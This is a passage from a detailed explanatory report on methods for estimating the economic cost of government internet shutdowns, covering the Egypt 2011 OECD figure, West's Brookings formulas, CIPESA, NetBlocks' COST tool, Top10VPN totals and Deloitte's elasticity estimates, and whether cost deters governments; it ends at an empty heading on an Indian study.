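# Estimated costs of internet shutdowns, and whether cost restrains governments from ordering them

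## What internet shutdowns are and why their cost became an argument against them

An internet shutdown is a government-ordered disruption of internet access or of particular online services. Governments have imposed shutdowns during protests, elections, wars and school examinations, usually by telling telecommunications companies to disconnect their customers or block certain sites and apps. Since 2011, economists, campaign groups and consultancies have estimated what shutdowns cost, partly in the hope that knowing the cost would deter governments from ordering them.

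### Definitions and forms

Most counts of shutdowns use a definition from the #KeepItOn coalition, which campaigns to end them and has more than 366 members in 106 countries, according to Rosson and Anthonio in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*. Access Now, the digital-rights group that runs the coalition, keeps a tally going back to 2016. Its *KeepItOn data methodology* defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption, longer than an hour, that makes communications inaccessible or effectively unusable for a population or in a place. Blocked messaging and social platforms qualify because billions of people use the internet mainly through them, but Access Now classes blocked news sites as censorship. The tally also includes damage that a foreign army does to networks across a border, which falls outside the definition used here. Access Now counts a schedule of cuts across a whole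 exam season as one shutdown, and a block that lasts for years as one shutdown per year, so the number of shutdowns in a country is a poor guide to their cost.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet and belongs to the same coalition, has kept a separate record since 2019. Its *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* counts the blocking of a service only if the block is nationwide and affects one of the country's ten leading web services. The two tallies therefore differ even for the same country and year.

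A blackout removes all internet access. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* describes a national one in Tanzania that lasted five days around the October 2025 election. A regional blackout covers only a province or district. The one in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, lasted about 819 days during the civil war there, according to the Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026). A mobile-only cut leaves fixed lines working. In February 2016, Indian authorities switched off mobile internet in the city of Rohtak for more than a week during street demonstrations, according to *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

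An app block stops particular services and leaves the rest of the internet working. On 2 May 2016 a Brazilian judge ordered five wireless operators to block WhatsApp, and some 100 million users lost it for a day. Throttling slows connections until most services are unusable. In 2016 people on certain mobile networks in one neighbourhood of Bahrain lost usable internet every night, according to a panellist in *From Arab Spring to Cheating Students in India* (2016), the Brookings Institution's transcript of a public discussion. A shutdown can change from one form to another within days. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia throttled Twitter (now X), then blocked it outright on 4 March.

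An estimate of a shutdown's cost has to account for its form, which affects how much activity stops and for how long. In the Internet Society data, 83.1 percent of national shutdowns lasted a day or less, while app blocks still in force had a median age of more than 900 days. A daily loss figure that is about right for the first day of a blackout will be badly wrong for the 900th day of an app block, when most users have found another app or a way around the block. *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* explains that Top10VPN, which published it, drops a social media block from its yearly cost totals after 365 days for this reason. Top10VPN is a website that recommends VPNs (software that routes traffic around a block), so it has a commercial interest in public attention to shutdowns.

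### Daily GDP, direct loss and indirect loss

Nearly every estimate starts from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, minus what producers buy from one another. Daily GDP is GDP divided by 365. A country with a GDP of $36.5 billion has a daily GDP of $100 million, so its economy normally produces $200 million in two days. A two-day blackout costs much less than that, because farms, building sites and most factories keep working.

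A shutdown cannot affect all of GDP. Taylor Reynolds, an economist who worked on the first widely quoted estimate, told an audience at the Brookings Institution that businesses produce only about 60 percent of GDP. Much of the rest consists of items such as imputed rent, which is the rent statisticians assume homeowners pay themselves. A loss of 3 percent of GDP is therefore a loss of 5 percent of the part that a shutdown could affect. Dividing by 365 to get a daily figure also treats every day as equal, though shutdowns on a public holiday and on the last working day of the month interrupt different amounts of business.

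Direct loss is income lost because the disrupted service itself is off, such as a phone company's revenue from data and calls. Indirect loss is the resulting loss elsewhere in the economy, such as when a hotel gets no bookings or a call centre cannot reach its clients. Authors draw the line between the two in different places, so two estimates of direct loss may measure very different things. In the estimate Reynolds worked on, only telecommunications revenue was direct, and online shopping was a secondary effect. West treated the whole internet-based part of the economy as the direct loss, then added a multiplier for knock-on losses in other businesses. Reynolds also used "indirect" for benefits that GDP never records, such as the value people get from a free service.

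Substitution complicates both kinds. Someone who cannot send an email may send a text message and still get the business done. Reynolds said such estimates are too high in some respects and too low in others, with the estimator "kind of hoping that everything works out in the middle". He thought they could show little more than the general size of the problem.

### Egypt, 2011

On 28 January 2011, three days after mass protests began against President Hosni Mubarak, the Egyptian government made the country's internet providers cut their international connections. The cut lasted five days, and mobile phone service also went down. Roughly 23 million Egyptians, more than a quarter of the population, used the internet regularly. *Political and Economic Implications of Authoritarian Control of the Internet* (Arnaudo, Alva and colleagues, 2013) reviewed more than 600 earlier cases of government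 interference and found no complete disconnection on that scale.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body that compiles economic statistics for its mostly wealthy member states, had the data to estimate the shutdown's cost because it was reviewing Egypt's telecommunications sector at the government's request. Reynolds and several colleagues had plane tickets to Cairo for that January. One of them, Arthur Mickoleit, suggested using the figures the government had already provided to work out what the shutdown was costing. They did the calculation quickly and published it on the OECD's website in early February.

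Egypt's blocked telephone and internet services brought in about $18 million a day, so the estimate for five days was $90 million. The OECD statement, reproduced in full in *The economic impact of shutting down Internet and mobile phone services* (Werthein, 2011), added that the lost revenue amounted "on a yearly scale" to roughly 3 to 4 percent of GDP. That percentage compares one day's lost revenue with one day's GDP, which puts daily GDP at between $450 million and $600 million. It does not mean that five days offline cost Egypt 3 to 4 percent of its annual output, since $90 million was about 0.05 percent of that output.

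The OECD called its figure a minimum and said it excluded online commerce, tourism, and the call centres and other outsourcing firms that served foreign customers and had earned about $1 billion in 2010. Reynolds later gave an example of the damage abroad. Vodafone's mobile network in New Zealand sent about a third of its customer service traffic to call centres in Egypt, and its customers could not get through. The OECD also expected longer-lasting harm that it did not try to estimate. Associated Press' *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011) reported the OECD's warning that Egypt would find it much harder to assure foreign companies that its networks were reliable.

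It is fair to call the $90 million estimate a "minimum" because it omits whole industries, but it may overstate the loss of telecommunications revenue itself. The calculation counts a full day's revenue as lost for every day of the shutdown, yet customers on monthly contracts may have paid for the days without service, and people may have made some of the missed calls once service returned. Revenue is also larger than the value added that GDP measures, since a phone company spends part of its income on other firms' goods. And the $90 million covers mobile phone service as well as the internet. Egypt then had 55 million mobile subscriptions and only about 1.1 million fixed broadband lines, so an estimate for the internet alone would probably have been much lower.

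People who repeated the figure left out most of these qualifications. Reynolds recalled that the number "went all over the place" because people wanted some measure of the damage and nobody else had one. Five years later, West opened his study by saying that the shutdown had cost Egypt $90 million, without mentioning that the figure covered only telecommunications revenue.

### The argument from cost

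West's study estimated that shutdowns cost the world at least $2.4 billion in the year to June 2016. A speaker at its launch said that authoritarian governments will accept harm to human rights to stay in power, but that they also tell the world they are open for business. He and his colleagues therefore wrote about money to appeal to the "self-interest" of the officials who order shutdowns. The Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, made a similar appeal in *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, which urged governments to stop judging shutdowns solely as a matter of politics or security.

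In December 2018 NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions and campaigns for digital rights, launched the Cost of Shutdown Tool (COST), an online calculator that estimates the cost of a disruption in any country, by type and duration. Its founder, Alp Toker, said in *NetBlocks tool tracks cost of internet shutdowns* (Trudeau, 2018) that appeals to free expression often fail but "financial figures make authorities listen". In its launch announcement, NetBlocks (2018) wrote of making governments "think twice" and mentioned that letters to Ethiopian officials had already cited one of the tool's estimates.

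The Internet Society helped launch COST and later built its own calculator, NetLoss. NetLoss uses a statistical model of many countries, whereas COST applies formulas from earlier studies (Internet Society, 2025). Top10VPN takes its yearly totals from COST. All of these organisations want shutdowns to end, and high figures support that aim better than low ones. This gives readers reason to check the assumptions behind the figures, though it does not show that the figures are wrong.

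The argument that cost restrains governments needs four things to be true at once:

1. The cost of the shutdown is large.
2. The government knows that it is large.
3. The cost falls on the people who decide.
4. The cost outweighs what those people expect to gain.

If any of these conditions is false, an accurate estimate can circulate widely and change nothing. The following sections test each condition against the evidence. The Egyptian case already shows that one can hold while another fails.

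Egyptian officials had the relevant numbers before the shutdown, since they had supplied them to the OECD. Reynolds described the communications ministry as forward-thinking and felt sure it had no part in the decision, which "must have come from somewhere else". He concluded that campaigners should direct their figures to economic ministers and heads of government, because communications ministries already understand the damage.

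The public bore most of the cost. Arnaudo and colleagues argue that a self-interested ruler will try to keep the connections he needs and cut those that serve everyone else. One Egyptian provider, Noor, stayed online for a while after the others had gone offline. Arnaudo and colleagues reject the explanation commentators offered at the time, that the government was protecting the stock exchange. Keeping approved users connected, known as selective access or whitelisting, lowers the cost for the people in charge but not for anyone else.

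In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak, his prime minister and his interior minister a total of 540 million Egyptian pounds for the damage the shutdown did to the national economy. The fine was worth about $90 million, as much as the OECD's estimate of the shutdown's cost, and the three were to pay it out of their own money, according to DW's *Legally accountable* (2011). Mubarak had lost power by then, so the fine could not have influenced his decision in January. Egypt's Supreme Administrative Court cancelled it in 2018, as Egypt Today's *Cairo court abolish LE 540M fine for Mubarak, Adly* (2018) reported.

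Mubarak hoped the shutdown would keep him in office. He faced what political scientists call the dictator's digital dilemma, in which a ruler can either leave the network running for protesters to use or switch it off and damage the economy. He switched it off and still fell two weeks later. But a ruler decides based on what he expects when he gives the order, and if he believes a shutdown will save his presidency, $18 million a day is a small loss by comparison.

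Deji Olukotun of Access Now said at the Brookings Institution discussion that methods of blocking were becoming more precise, and that a government might one day disconnect only the six people it wanted to silence at a protest. Such an order would cost the economy almost nothing, so a campaign that had objected only to the expense would have no argument against it.

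## Estimating the loss from the digital economy's share of GDP

Many published figures for the cost of a shutdown assume that a day without the internet costs a country the share of daily GDP that comes from internet-based activity. *Intentional Internet Disruptions in Africa* (2018), a review from CIPIT, a research centre at a Kenyan university, gives this as an equation: if the internet contributes x to an economy, cutting access costs x. This holds only if people find no substitute and do not make up the lost activity once service returns. A shop that fills two days of orders on the third day loses much less than two days of online sales.

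West expressed this reasoning as formulas in 2016. An African policy group published its own version a year later, and NetBlocks then based its COST tool on both.

### West's formulas

West gathered reports of 81 shutdowns in 19 countries between July 2015 and June 2016, from English-language news, internet searches and lists that non-profit groups kept. For a national blackout he calculated:

loss = GDP × (days ÷ 365) × digital-economy share × 2.54

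The factor of 2.54 is 1 for the direct loss plus 1.54 for knock-on losses. For a regional blackout, he also multiplied by the region's share of the population. For a mobile-only cut, he multiplied by the percentage of people with mobile subscriptions, and for a regional mobile cut, by both percentages. For an app block, he replaced the digital economy's share of GDP with 0.23 percent, an estimate of what free online services are worth.

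In his example for the United States, West multiplied a GDP of $18.438 trillion by a digital-economy share of 6 percent to get about $1.1 trillion of internet-based activity a year. He then multiplied that by 2.54 to estimate a loss of $2.8 trillion for a year-long blackout, or about $54 billion for a week. The estimated loss per week is the same however long the blackout lasts.

The digital-economy shares came from Boston Consulting Group, which added up spending and investment connected with the internet and projected the totals to 2016. The shares ranged from 1.5 percent of GDP in Indonesia to 12.4 percent in the United Kingdom, with Russia at 2.8 percent and India at 5.6 percent. The average for developing nations was 4.9 percent, and West seems to have used it where he had no national figure. His estimate of $209.6 million for Iraq, which was offline for a total of 2.75 days, fits a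 share of 4.9 percent and a GDP of about $223 billion.

These shares are uncertain. In an endnote, West listed estimates published in 2011 by another consultancy, McKinsey, which put the internet economy at 5.4 percent of GDP in the United Kingdom, 3.2 percent in India and 0.8 percent in Russia. Some of the gap reflects growth between the two sets of figures, but growth is unlikely to explain why the figures for Russia differ by a factor of 3.5. A share based on spending also includes money that a short blackout barely affects, such as laptop purchases and monthly broadband bills.

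The adjustments for region, type of connection and duration are rough too. Multiplying by population assumes that people in a remote province produce as much online as people in the capital. A mobile subscription may cover only calls and texts, so the subscription rate is a poor measure of how much business depends on mobile data. Dividing the year into equal hours gives a shutdown at night the same cost as an equally long one during office hours. One of the Syrian blackouts on West's list, for example, ran from six to eight in the morning, local time.

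West did not list the population shares he used, so his regional figures are hard to check. He estimated that the mobile cut in Rohtak, which lasted more than a week, cost $190 million. With Indian GDP at about $2 trillion, his formula gives close to $800 million a day for a nationwide blackout. Rohtak district has about a million of India's 1.3 billion people, so its share would be roughly $0.6 million a day even if every connection there were mobile. The published figure makes sense only if it covers a much larger area, such as the whole state of Haryana, with about 25 million people. As printed, West's formula for regional mobile cuts also includes the multiplier twice, and it is unclear whether his calculation did. Such cuts account for $935 million of his world total.

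The estimated losses totaled $2.43 billion. India lost $968 million, Saudi Arabia $465 million, Morocco $320 million and Iraq $210 million. The 36 national blackouts, which are probably what most people imagine an internet shutdown to be, cost $295 million together because most lasted only a few hours.

### App blocks and the 0.23 percent

On 1 January 2016 Morocco's telecommunications regulator blocked internet voice calls on Skype, Viber, WhatsApp and similar services. West counted 182 days, up to the end of his study period. He did not print the GDP figure he used, but his result implies $110.0 billion. The calculation then runs as follows:

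1. Output over 182 days: $110.0 billion × 182 ÷ 365 = $54.9 billion.
2. Direct loss: $54.9 billion × 0.23 percent = $126 million.
3. Loss with the multiplier: $126 million × 2.54 = $320 million.

The 0.23 percent in the middle step is an American figure from research by Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, on how much Americans gained in 2013 from free services such as Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, WhatsApp and Wikipedia. West wrote that reliance on these services added 0.23 percent to national GDP. But *The Attention Economy* (Brynjolfsson and Oh 2016) estimates value that GDP does not record. People pay nothing for these services, so the usual method of adding up sales misses most of the benefit. Brynjolfsson and Oh estimated the gain to consumers by using the time people spend on a service as a substitute for a price.

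Losing this benefit is a real harm, but subtracting it from GDP is a mistake because it was never part of GDP. Applying the multiplier makes the error larger. A multiplier represents the spending that a business passes on to suppliers and staff, and an hour spent reading Wikipedia generates no such payments.

The figure also covers far more than Morocco blocked. Moroccans could still search on Google, watch YouTube and send written messages on WhatsApp, but the formula counts the whole group of services as lost. If voice calls made up a third of the group's value, which is only a guess, the direct loss would fall from $126 million to $42 million. Some callers must also have gone back to paying for ordinary phone calls, and their payments to Moroccan telephone companies would, if anything, have raised measured GDP. Saudi authorities restricted messaging and calling apps in May 2016, mainly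 because operators were losing revenue, according to local reports.

West attributed $1.04 billion, or 43 percent of the world total, to 14 national app blocks in eight countries: Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Brazil, Bangladesh, Turkey, Algeria, Vietnam and Uganda. Saudi Arabia and Morocco account for three-quarters of that sum. The entire $1.04 billion depends on the 0.23 percent figure, so halving that figure would cut the world total by about a fifth.

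The published tables also contain an error. West listed five days of blocking for Brazil, but the $116 million he gave matches three days at the $39 million he reported for the one-day WhatsApp block in May. His total for app blocks also implies three days. Anyone who divides Brazil's cost by the five listed days will get $23 million a day, well below the $39 million West used.

### Where the multiplier comes from

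West took the 1.54 from *Economic Value of the Advertising-Supported Internet Ecosystem* (Deighton and Quelch, 2009), a study by two Harvard Business School professors working with a consulting firm. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association for online advertising, paid for it. Deighton and Quelch counted 1.2 million Americans who built or ran the internet, or sold or advertised through it, as their job. They then assumed that each of these jobs supported another 1.54 elsewhere in the economy, such as in other business services, for a total of 3.05 million.

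Deighton and Quelch estimated that the rest of the American economy paid the internet sector $175 billion a year. With indirect effects included, they wrote, the figure would be $444 billion "if the same multiplier is used" as for jobs. West described the multiplier as "documented" by Quelch and, when quoting the sentence about jobs, inserted "and payments" in brackets. He used this multiplier, which was an assumption about American employment, to estimate lost output in Iraq and Morocco.

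A jobs multiplier is also poorly suited to a short shutdown, because it estimates how much other employment depends on an industry that operates year after year. If the industry disappeared, its suppliers would permanently lose a customer and its former employees would spend less in local shops. But during a two-day blackout, most companies keep paying their staff and keep their suppliers under contract. Using the multiplier probably also counts some of the loss twice. The price a customer pays includes the work of the seller's suppliers, so a share of GDP based on spending already captures part of what the multiplier adds.

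Without the multiplier of 1.54, West's world total would be $957 million. Shutdowns can cause knock-on losses, though. A blackout that stops card payments can halt sales in shops outside the digital economy, and the loss there may exceed the loss online. The multiplier does not measure how often that happens.

West called his total conservative because it left out lost tax revenue, lower productivity, barriers to business expansion and damaged confidence. Investors who stay away after a shutdown would add to the cost. But adding lost tax revenue to lost GDP would count the same money twice, because governments collect tax out of the income that GDP measures. Lost tax revenue does matter for showing what a shutdown costs the treasury.

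### The CIPESA model for African countries

The Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a group that researches internet policy and campaigns for digital rights, argued that formulas like West's were poorly suited to African economies. According to The Register's *Cost of Africa's internet shutdowns?* (2017), CIPESA objected to inputs such as connection speeds, the percentage of businesses online and online sales as a share of GDP. Much African business is informal, many people depend on mobile money, and others go online at shared public facilities.

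CIPESA's formula adds three amounts:

total loss = lost internet GDP + lost savings and efficiency from digital working + effect on country risk

Like West's direct loss, the lost internet GDP is the contribution of internet services to GDP for the length of the disruption. For an app block, CIPESA used only the blocked service's contribution to the internet economy, as Advocacy Assembly's *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, a guide for journalists and campaigners, explains. This avoids one of the problems with the Moroccan estimate, if someone can measure what a single app contributes.

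CIPESA estimated the lost savings from the number of businesses a shutdown takes offline and the amount they normally save by working online. It multiplied the result by an "internet confidence deprivation ratio" to allow for businesses losing trust in the network. The effect on country risk is the extra return that investors demand to invest in a country that shuts down its internet. Advocacy Assembly describes a calculation that starts from a risk-free interest rate and market conditions and adds a "disruption markup".

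Both additions cover real losses, but they are hard to quantify. CIPESA's *Report Launch* (2017) argues that losses last well beyond the days offline, because a shutdown unsettles supply chains and raises a country's risk profile. But when a country blocks the internet during a disputed election, investors' opinion of it also depends on the election, and separating the two effects takes evidence from many cases. Advocacy Assembly acknowledges that CIPESA had to estimate the indirect costs because evidence was limited. The additions may also overlap with the lost internet GDP, since the earnings a business loses while its systems are offline could be counted in both.

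CIPESA estimated that internet shutdowns since 2015 had cost ten countries $237 million over 236 days, or about $1 million a day. Ethiopia lost $132 million in 36 days of national and regional shutdowns and seven days of social media blocks. Cameroon lost $39 million in 93 days. CIPESA estimated that a shutdown in Kenya, one of the region's most advanced economies, would cost $6.3 million a day.

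CIPESA counted more kinds of harm than West, but its estimates can be much lower. For Kenya, with a GDP of roughly $70 billion and the 4.9 percent average share, West's formula would give a loss of about $24 million a day, nearly four times CIPESA's figure. Quartz's *Internet shutdowns are increasingly taking a toll on Africa's economies* took CIPESA's estimates as evidence that shutdowns were doing more damage than earlier work had documented, but for Kenya, at least, CIPESA's estimate is the lower one. The size of the direct loss and the choice of multiplier affect the estimate more than the number of harms counted.

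The informal economy remains a problem for both methods. CIPIT cites an estimate that 37.65 percent of economic activity in 49 African countries goes unrecorded. True output is then 60 percent higher than recorded GDP if the estimate is a percentage of all activity, or 38 percent higher if it is a percentage of recorded GDP. Scaling up the loss by either amount would assume that informal traders depend on the internet as much as registered companies do. Market sellers who take mobile money may depend on it more, and subsistence farmers hardly at all. None of the three amounts in CIPESA's formula measures informal trade separately, although Quartz wrote that the method covers informal economies.

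### COST and its yearly escalators

COST uses West's method for most of the world and CIPESA's model for sub-Saharan Africa, as NetBlocks explained when it launched the tool. Before the launch, NetBlocks had used COST to estimate losses of $30 million from a shutdown in Sri Lanka and $40 million from several days of outages in Iraq.

NetBlocks describes the results as rough estimates. The Internet Society called them a "best-effort assessment" in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns*. The tool produces only national figures, so users must scale them down for a regional shutdown.

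COST's figures rise over time partly because NetBlocks has increased older figures by fixed annual percentages, without new measurements. According to the change log in NetBlocks' *Cost of Shutdown Tool*, on 9 November 2021 it updated GDP and other data to 2020 and made three other changes. For G20 countries, NetBlocks increased the digital-economy share by 10 percent for each year since the figures were published. For countries where the tool uses the CIPESA model, it increased CIPESA's figures by 20 percent a year. For all other countries, it estimated the digital-economy share from updated statistics on communications technology.

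As of August 2026, this was the latest change listed, so the escalators appear to still apply. The wording doesn't make clear whether the tool adds another increase every year or stopped doing so in 2021. If the increases continue and compound, they multiply the original figures by the amounts below, counting from 2016 for West's study and 2017 for CIPESA's.

| Year | G20 digital-economy share, 10% a year | CIPESA figures, 20% a year |
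|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| 2026 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 2030 | 3.8 | 10.7 |

Raising the digital economy's share of GDP by 10 percent a year multiplies the estimated cost of an identical shutdown by 2.6 over ten years, even if GDP stays the same. Some increase is reasonable, since economies depend more on the internet than they did in 2016. But this rate implies that internet-based activity grows about 10 percent faster than the rest of GDP every year in every G20 country. NetBlocks gives no source for the rate in the change log.

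With this method, the United Kingdom's digital share of GDP would rise from Boston Consulting Group's 12.4 percent to 32 percent in 2026. Using West's multiplier, a British blackout would then cost 82 percent of daily GDP, although businesses produce only about 60 percent of GDP by Reynolds' estimate. In 2029 the estimated loss would exceed the country's entire daily GDP. If NetBlocks fixed the increase at its 2021 level, the British loss would stay at about 51 percent of daily GDP, which is still hard to believe.

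Using old GDP data has the opposite effect, because it lowers the estimate for any country whose GDP in dollars has grown since 2020. The two errors would cancel out only by chance, and their balance differs between countries. Comparisons across regions are therefore weak. For example, COST might apply a 10 percent escalator to India, a 20 percent escalator to Uganda and a formula based on technology statistics to Iraq.

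COST's estimates are a poor basis for deciding whether shutdowns have become more expensive over time, because part of any rise comes from the tool's escalators. Testing whether rising costs have restrained governments requires removing the escalators first.

### Top10VPN's yearly totals

The VPN review business Top10VPN has used COST to estimate total worldwide losses for every year since 2019. The figures below come from Top10VPN's report on 2025.

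| Year | Shutdowns | Countries | Hours | Cost, $ billion | Costliest country, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | 22 | 19,207 | 8.07 | Iraq, 2.3 |
| 2020 | 93 | 21 | 27,165 | 4.01 | India, 2.8 |
| 2021 | 51 | 22 | 34,595 | 5.62 | Myanmar, 2.8 |
| 2022 | 114 | 23 | 46,788 | 24.61 | Russia, 21.59 |
| 2023 | 196 | 25 | 58,807 | 9.13 | Russia, 4.02 |
| 2024 | 167 | 28 | 70,451 | 7.69 | Pakistan, 1.62 |
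| 2025 | 212 | 28 | 120,095 | 19.7 | Russia, 11.9 |

Shutdown hours rose every year, while the cost varied with which countries imposed the shutdowns. Russia accounted for 88 percent of the world's losses in 2022 and 60 percent in 2025. All other countries together lost $7.8 billion in 2025, about as much as the whole world, including Russia, lost in 2024. The reported 156 percent increase between those years therefore came almost entirely from Russia. Losses in sub-Saharan Africa fell from $1.56 billion to $1.11 billion over the same period, according to *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025* (Njoya, 2026).

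Top10VPN includes blackouts, social media blocks, and throttling severe enough to leave only calls and text messages. It scales the cost of a regional shutdown by the region's share of national GDP, which is better than West's use of population. It scales the cost of a shutdown that affects only some internet providers by their market share. It leaves out very small disruptions, such as Jordan's blocks on messaging apps in 2025, which lasted at most 90 minutes at a time and affected only a few phone masts near examination centres.

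Overlapping disruptions count separately. If a region has a mobile blackout while its fixed lines have a social media block, both add to the total hours. This explains how Russia accumulated 37,166 hours of disruption in 2025 (Context, 2026), although a year has only 8,760 hours. The practice is reasonable when the restrictions affect different people, but it can inflate the estimated cost when they affect the same people.

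Russia's 2022 figure may be an example. Top10VPN attributes that year's record to Russian bans on social media. For Russia's 2020 GDP of about $1.5 trillion, West's formula gives a loss of roughly $8.7 billion from a full year without any of the free services that Brynjolfsson and Oh studied. Top10VPN's figure of $21.59 billion is two and a half times as much. Applying the full 0.23 percent separately to each of several banned platforms would produce a gap that large, but so would large losses from other shutdowns or different settings in COST.

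The rule that stops counting a social media block after 365 days has a large effect on the trend in estimated losses. Russia's bans stayed in force in 2023, but most of that year fell outside the limit, so Russia's recorded loss fell from $21.59 billion to $4.02 billion, and the world total fell with it. The damage from a block presumably fades gradually, but the rule counts the full cost through day 365 and nothing afterward.

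Top10VPN makes an exception to the rule when a government restores a long-blocked platform during the year, and includes the full cost for that year. It therefore attributes ten months of losses to a government that lifts a three-year-old block in November, but none to a government that keeps such a block in place. This makes the totals unsuitable for rewarding or shaming individual governments over old blocks.

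Russia's 2025 figure depends partly on how Top10VPN classified a new technique for restricting websites. Russian networks let through only about the first 16 kilobytes of data from many Western websites, including those that use Cloudflare, a company that delivers a large share of web traffic. Most modern pages would not load, even though the connection worked. Top10VPN treated this "16 KB Curtain" as the loss of a platform and put its cost at $3.73 billion, which is 31 percent of its estimate for Russia and 19 percent of its world total. It called the figure a high-level approximation. Top10VPN also merged similar local cuts that happened at the same time, because one Russian monitoring group had counted more than 600 incidents over the summer.

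Top10VPN revises its figures after publication. TechRadar's *Government-imposed internet shutdowns cost over $7 billion in 2024* reported 88,788 hours of disruption for 2024, but the current version of Top10VPN's report gives 70,451. Advocacy Assembly quoted a total of $9.01 billion for 2023, which is now $9.13 billion. News reports also introduce errors. Context wrote that 28 blackouts had cost $19.7 billion in 2025, but 28 was the number of countries. It is safer to quote a total from the report itself and give the date of the version.

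Top10VPN has estimated the cost of individual shutdowns in 2026. Its head of research told Context that Uganda's election blackout in January cost $3.8 million a day, or $16 million over 101 hours, and that social media blocks had since added $8.6 million. He put Iran's loss at $37.4 million a day. If COST has raised CIPESA's figures by 20 percent in each of the eight full years since their publication, the same Ugandan blackout would have cost about $0.9 million a day in 2017, all else being equal.

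In January 2026, the Internet Society estimated on its *Internet Shutdowns* page that shutdowns worldwide had cost about $83 million in GDP over the previous twelve months. Top10VPN's total for 2025, almost the same period, was $19.7 billion, more than 200 times as much.

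## Estimating the loss from statistical relationships between internet use and output

The Internet Society's far lower total comes from NetLoss, which uses past statistics on internet use and output rather than the digital economy's share of GDP. With this method, economists estimate how much output tends to change when internet use does, based on data from many countries or regions, and apply that relationship in reverse to a shutdown. The main number they need is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another changes by 1 percent. If GDP rises by 0.2 percent whenever internet traffic rises by 1 percent, the elasticity is 0.2.

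Unlike West's formula, this approach can capture gains outside the digital economy. If a farmer gets a better price for his vegetables by checking prices online, the gain should appear in the relationship between internet use and GDP, even though vegetable sales aren't counted as part of the digital economy. The approach also needs no multiplier, because GDP already includes knock-on effects. The main difficulty is that internet use can raise output, but people also buy more data as they get richer, so a simple comparison overstates the internet's effect.

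### Deloitte's estimate for Facebook

Facebook, whose services governments often block, paid the consulting firm Deloitte to estimate the cost of shutdowns. Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016) took its main elasticity from the firm's earlier work on 14 countries between 2005 and 2010. In that work, doubling mobile data use added an average of 0.5 percentage points to annual growth in GDP per person, with effects ranging from 0.03 to 1.42 points across countries.

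Deloitte sorted countries into three groups, mainly by the percentage of people online: above 79 percent, 49 to 79 percent, and below 49 percent. GDP per person averaged $43,500 in the most connected group. A rough version of the calculation for that group uses 0.74 percent in its first step, which is the elasticity that Deloitte's published results imply.

1. Doubling mobile data use raises GDP per person by about 0.74 percent over a year, so Deloitte assumes that a year without mobile data would lower it by 0.74 percent, or $321.
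2. Dividing by 365 gives $0.88 per person per day, or $8.8 million for every 10 million people.
3. Another study found that GDP responds about 1.4 times as strongly to extra fixed lines as to extra mobile lines. After adjusting for how common fixed broadband is, Deloitte puts the loss from cutting fixed lines at $14.8 million.
4. The total is $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people.

The table gives the results for all three groups, in millions of dollars per day for every 10 million people. The last two columns show Deloitte's estimates from two other methods, for comparison. One uses spending on the internet as a share of GDP, as West did but without his multiplier. The other uses an elasticity for the number of broadband connections, which amounts to a loss of 6.3 percent of daily GDP everywhere.

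| Connectivity | GDP per person | Mobile | Fixed | Total | Spending method | Connections method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $43,500 | 8.8 | 14.8 | 23.6 | 45 | 75.2 |
| Medium | $16,500 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 6.6 | 7.1 | 28.3 |
| Low | $6,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 10.5 |

In Deloitte's example of a highly connected country with 60 million people, a blackout would cost about $141 million a day, or 1.9 percent of daily GDP. The share was 1 percent in its medium-connectivity example and 0.4 percent in its low-connectivity one. The 1 percent is misleading because Deloitte multiplied the group's average loss by the population of a country much richer than the group's average. For a country with the group's average GDP per person, the average loss of $6.6 million is 1.5 percent of daily GDP.

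These estimates are small compared with West's. Deloitte placed India in the low group, so a national blackout there would cost about $80 million a day for 1.3 billion people, while West's formula gives close to $800 million.

### Why the figures may be an upper bound

Deloitte wrote that its estimates may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns, because the elasticities come from changes over whole years. Over a year or more, better connections help people learn skills, start companies and find foreign customers. The elasticities include some of those gains, which a one-day blackout does not undo. People can also put off some purchases and tasks until service returns, though Deloitte noted that this gets harder as a shutdown goes on.

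The estimates could still be too low, even for a short shutdown. The elasticity measures the gain from using more data, and people tend to adopt the most valuable uses first. Doubling someone's mobile data may mean more video, while cutting it to zero also stops payments and orders. Deloitte assumed that losing all mobile data reduces output by as much as doubling it raises output. If each halving of data use instead reduced output by that amount, the loss would grow without limit as use approached zero. An elasticity estimated from moderate changes is therefore not enough to determine the cost of a complete blackout.

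Like West's formula, this method gives every day of a shutdown the same cost. But Deloitte cited a study of the American Midwest in which a ten-day internet outage cost the car parts industry and its trading partners more than $65 million, with heavier losses towards the end, presumably because stocks ran low. The elasticities also date from a time when mobile internet was new in the countries they describe, and Deloitte warned readers not to rely on its results in later periods.

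To estimate the loss from throttling, Deloitte assumed, based on a study of 34 OECD countries, that doubling broadband speed adds 0.3 percent to a year's GDP. Halving speeds for a day would then cost 0.15 percent of daily GDP, and reducing them by 30 percent would cost 0.09 percent. Deloitte used the lowest estimate of the effect of speed on GDP that it found in the literature. With the highest, halving speeds would cost 4.9 percent of daily GDP.

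Neither figure suits the throttling that governments usually order, which makes most services unusable. Deloitte's throttling calculation gives a loss of only 0.3 percent of daily GDP when speed falls to zero, but that is a blackout, which Deloitte elsewhere estimates costs up to 1.9 percent. Severe throttling is better treated as a blackout, and Deloitte acknowledged that its throttling estimates may be too low once services stop working.

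### ICRIER's study of India

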